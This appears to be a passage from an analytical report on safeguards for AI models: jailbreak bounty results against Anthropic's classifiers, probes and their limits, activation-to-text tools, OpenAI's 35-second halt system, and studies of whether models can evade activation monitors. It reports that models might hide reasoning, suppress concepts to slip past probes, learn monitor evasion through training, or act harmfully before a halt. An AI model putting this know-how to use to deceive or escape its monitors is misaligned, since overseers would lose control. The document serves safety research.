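To test each version, Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. They had eight target questions, and Anthropic counted a weakness as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses found | Per 100,000 attempts |
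|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cascade without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The improvement is plausible but less certain than the rates suggest, because attackers found so few weaknesses. If the first two versions were equally weak, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour about a quarter of the time. The time attackers needed also suggests an improvement. They found four strategies that worked on all eight questions in the oldest version, after 27 hours on average, and only one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

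The final version, with probes, did best of all the systems. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a strategy that drew answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a good result for a controller that adds so little computation, but such a strategy may still exist. If attackers succeeded at a constant rate, no successes in 1,700 hours would still be compatible with an average of one every 570 hours or so, and a well-funded group could spend far longer than that.

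The previous version, a cascade without probes, shows how this kind of test can mislead. Participants in the paid programme also found no strategy that fully defeated it, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone who wants an answer to one dangerous question also needs a strategy that works only for that question, not for eight.

An attacker who gets past the classifiers can still end up with a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues studied two attack strategies that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent, because they forced the model to work awkwardly. Making attacks cumbersome is therefore a real benefit of a controller, but the gap between the two scores suggests that a better strategy might lower performance less.

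Anthropic has since automated some of the search for weaknesses in its classifiers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the automated system's findings with those from its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. It used bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and concluded that the system had met its goal of at least matching all the participants combined. Automation should make it easier to retest a controller whenever the generator changes, which developers might not do if each test took hundreds of people several months.

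### When real inputs differ from the training data

A probe learns from a set of examples, but users then send it inputs that the set did not contain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that this is the main obstacle to using probes in practice. The change from short inputs to long ones was especially difficult, and a probe that worked well on short exchanges could fail on long ones.

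Length is a problem partly because of how a probe combines its token scores. If it averages them over the whole input, 50 harmful tokens make up half of a 100-token message but only 0.025 per cent of a 200,000-token document, so their signal almost disappears. Taking the highest score avoids this but gives the probe more chances to be wrong. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, 0.01 per cent of 100-token messages would do so, compared with 18 per cent of 200,000-token documents.

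A short window, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used in training, is a compromise between the two. It keeps the rest of the document from diluting a harmful passage, but it cannot by itself connect fragments that are thousands of tokens apart. The probe can detect a request split up this way only if the generator has already combined the fragments in its activations. Fu and colleagues found that models could often combine scattered parts without refusing the result, so a probe might well help there if its training included such cases.

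Google DeepMind's researchers also found that a probe works best when paired with a prompted classifier, an ordinary language model instructed to judge the exchange. The probe handles the easy cases with little compute and passes the uncertain ones to the model. Their findings shaped the probes Google now uses in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also cites evidence that probes are better than language models at catching requests written in cipher, which is another reason to expect the two to fail on different inputs.

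Two of the largest developers thus use much the same arrangement, in which a probe runs first, followed by a model that needs more compute. This is encouraging evidence that internal signals are useful outside the laboratory. It also means that neither company trusts a probe to make the final decision alone.

### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. If a model misbehaves in a way nobody anticipated, probes for weapons and hacking may miss it. Anthropic has therefore been developing tools that describe activations in ordinary language.

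Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, which sees only the description, tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average error

error = ‖h − h̃‖²

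where h is the original activation and h̃ is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the first copy has a reason to include it. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation among activations.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently assumed the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The method also revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

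However, the training only requires the descriptions to help the second copy reconstruct the activation, so they need not be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often got the theme right and the details wrong, for example by naming a king who did not appear in a text about his dynasty. A claim that recurred across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.

An investigator can treat such a description as a lead and check it by other means, as the researchers did with the Russian answers, but a monitor that has to decide within seconds whether to stop an agent cannot. The details that the descriptions get wrong may include whether the model is thinking about deleting the logs or about a rule against deleting them. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it has to run a full-sized copy of the model to write a paragraph about a single activation. It would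 be more practical as a later stage in a cascade.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's team wants to improve them quickly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to read. The team's position seems right, because an extra source of evidence can be useful even if it is often wrong in detail, as long as a person or a second system checks it before anything important depends on it.

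### What can happen in 35 seconds

When a monitor raises an alarm, something has to stop the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layered safeguards, from isolated environments during research to monitoring and blocking after release. One is a central system that connects all the computing jobs in which OpenAI's researchers run a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

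The system also stops output if the system itself fails. This is valuable because most of the controllers described so far let output continue when they fail. For example, if a SafeSwitch probe gives no reading, the refusal head stays off and the generator keeps running. OpenAI's design allows research to be interrupted so that the model never runs without a working off switch. It still does not help when the switch works but nobody realises they should use it.

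In 35 seconds, a model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce 3,500 more tokens, enough for a complete set of instructions. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 17 more actions. A thousand agents working in parallel could do almost ten hours of work in total before the last one stopped.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a model could copy about 4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, a small part of a large model's weights, which can occupy hundreds of gigabytes. But that is more than enough time to copy a password, and deleting a database or publishing a malicious package takes a single command. A fast halt therefore protects well against harm that builds up but poorly against a single irreversible step. To prevent such a step, the controller has to hold each action until it passes a check, which slows harmless actions too.

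As in the race between acting and stopping in people, the signal's timing matters as much as the speed of the response. The 35 seconds begin only once someone, or some program, has decided to intervene, so the time during which a model can do harm is

exposure = time to notice + time to decide + up to 35 seconds

If a monitor took ten minutes to raise an alarm and an engineer took five to respond, an instant off switch would shorten the total by less than 4 per cent. Better detection would save far more time. The halt system also covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, so the figure doesn't measure how quickly the company could stop an agent working for a customer.

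### Can the generator undermine its monitor?

All these arrangements assume that the generator does not work against its monitor. A model could try to deceive a text monitor by writing innocent-looking reasoning. Deceiving a probe sounds much harder, because the model would have to change its own activations. People can learn to control the activity of single neurons if they see a live measurement of it, a technique called neurofeedback. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do something similar.

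In one experiment, researchers gave ten open models, with 9 to 32 billion parameters, a score calculated from each model's own activations and asked them to raise or lower it. Each model was shown its new score after every turn. On the scale used, 98 per cent of a reference set of sentences fell within a 100-point range.

When models could write whatever they liked, one of them moved its activation score by 24 points in 20 turns. It may have controlled its activations, or it may just have learned which sentences scored well. To find out, the researchers had other models write the sentences and still scored the first model's activations. The other models moved the score by about as much, so a model did not need special access to its own internal state to do the task.

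In the next experiment, the researchers fixed the model's reply to the same sentence all 30 times, so the score could change only if the model processed the words differently. They compared sessions that displayed real scores with sessions that displayed random ones, to rule out changes that happen in any long conversation. Seven of the ten models showed no control over the score. Two Qwen models and one Gemma model could separate their "raise" and "lower" scores, but by at most 2 points. The effect was consistent, but it would rarely move a reading across a monitor's threshold.

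Baldelli and colleagues then used real safety monitors, including one for deception, and had eight models repeat sentences that the monitors would flag. No model learned to lower a monitor's score. One model could raise a score slightly, which would cause false alarms at worst. Letting the models reason first did not help them.

This result favors probes, but the test was narrow. A misbehaving model could choose its own words instead of repeating a fixed sentence, and the first experiment suggests that word choice changes the score far more than any internal effort does. Baldelli and colleagues also cite a study in which models were told not to think about a named concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The models weakened the concept's trace so much that probes usually missed it. Perhaps a model can suppress an unrelated concept more easily than it can process a deceptive sentence without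 representing the deception. If so, probes would be better at detecting what a model is doing than what it is planning.

Training is a more serious danger. Baldelli and colleagues cite evidence that finetuning can teach a model to evade activation monitors. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it. If training rewards a model whenever the monitor raises no alarm, the model earns the same reward for behaving well as for misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, so it may learn either. Developers therefore need to keep at least some monitors out of training, even though the behavior those monitors flag would provide useful examples of what to correct.

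The monitor itself can also be unreliable. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI companies often build the monitors for their internal agents from their own models. Such a monitor may share the agent's blind spots, as Yang's two Claude judges partly did, and if training has given the agent a hidden aim, a monitor built from the same model may have it too. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore treat a monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour and its trustworthiness as separate claims, each needing its own evidence.

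*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in many respects, in some cases faster than the institute had expected.

### Limits of the evidence from deployment

A company cannot calculate what share of harmful exchanges its controller stops, because it cannot count the ones that nobody noticed. Fifty correct alarms in a month could mean that the controller caught 50 of 51 harmful requests or 50 of 500. A fall in alarms could mean that fewer people are making harmful requests or that more of them are getting them past the controller.

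Comparing what two detectors catch gives a rough estimate of how many harmful exchanges both missed. Suppose one catches 40, the other catches 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second detector caught 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 per cent. If it catches 60 per cent of all harmful exchanges, the total is 30 / 0.6, or 50. The two lists together contain 46, so both detectors missed about four. This estimate assumes that the detectors fail independently. If they share a blind spot, their lists overlap more than those of independent detectors would, and the estimate comes out too low.

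Outsiders cannot make even this estimate because companies keep users' conversations private, with good reason. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what the 0.05 per cent of flagged exchanges contained or whether medical researchers bear most of the burden. OpenAI's published description of its halt system doesn't show how often staff have used it or how long they took to decide. The UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring says that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are still poorly understood.

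Almost all the results in this area come from the company that makes the product being tested. Anthropic built its classifiers, chose the target questions and judged whether its automated attacker had matched the bug bounties. A company in this position decides which tests to run and which to publish, and it has commercial reasons to prefer a low refusal rate and a clean safety record. The results may still be correct, and Cunningham and colleagues did disclose that experts had beaten their earlier cascade.

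Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose a similar arrangement, and OpenAI has agreed to a pilot. Evaluators with that access could plant test cases in an agent's ordinary work, without warning the team that runs the monitor, and count how many the monitor missed. The resulting miss rate would apply only to the cases they had thought to plant.
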